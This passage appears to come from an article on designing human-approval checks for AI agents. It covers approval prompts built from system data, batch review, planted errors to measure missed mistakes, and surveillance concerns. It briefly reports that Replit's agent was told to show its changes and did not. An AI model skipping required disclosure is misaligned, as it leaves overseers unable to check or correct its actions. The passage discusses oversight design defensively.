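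The software that decides when to ask for human approval must be separate from the model, since Replit's agent was told to show its changes and did not. The approval request should state which database the command will change, how many records it will affect and when the last backup was made. The software should take these facts directly from the system, because an agent's own summary could repeat the mistake that led to the request.

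For routine work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users review a completed batch of related changes together instead of approving each one. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to measure how often users miss them, which approval figures do not show. However, they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge staff.
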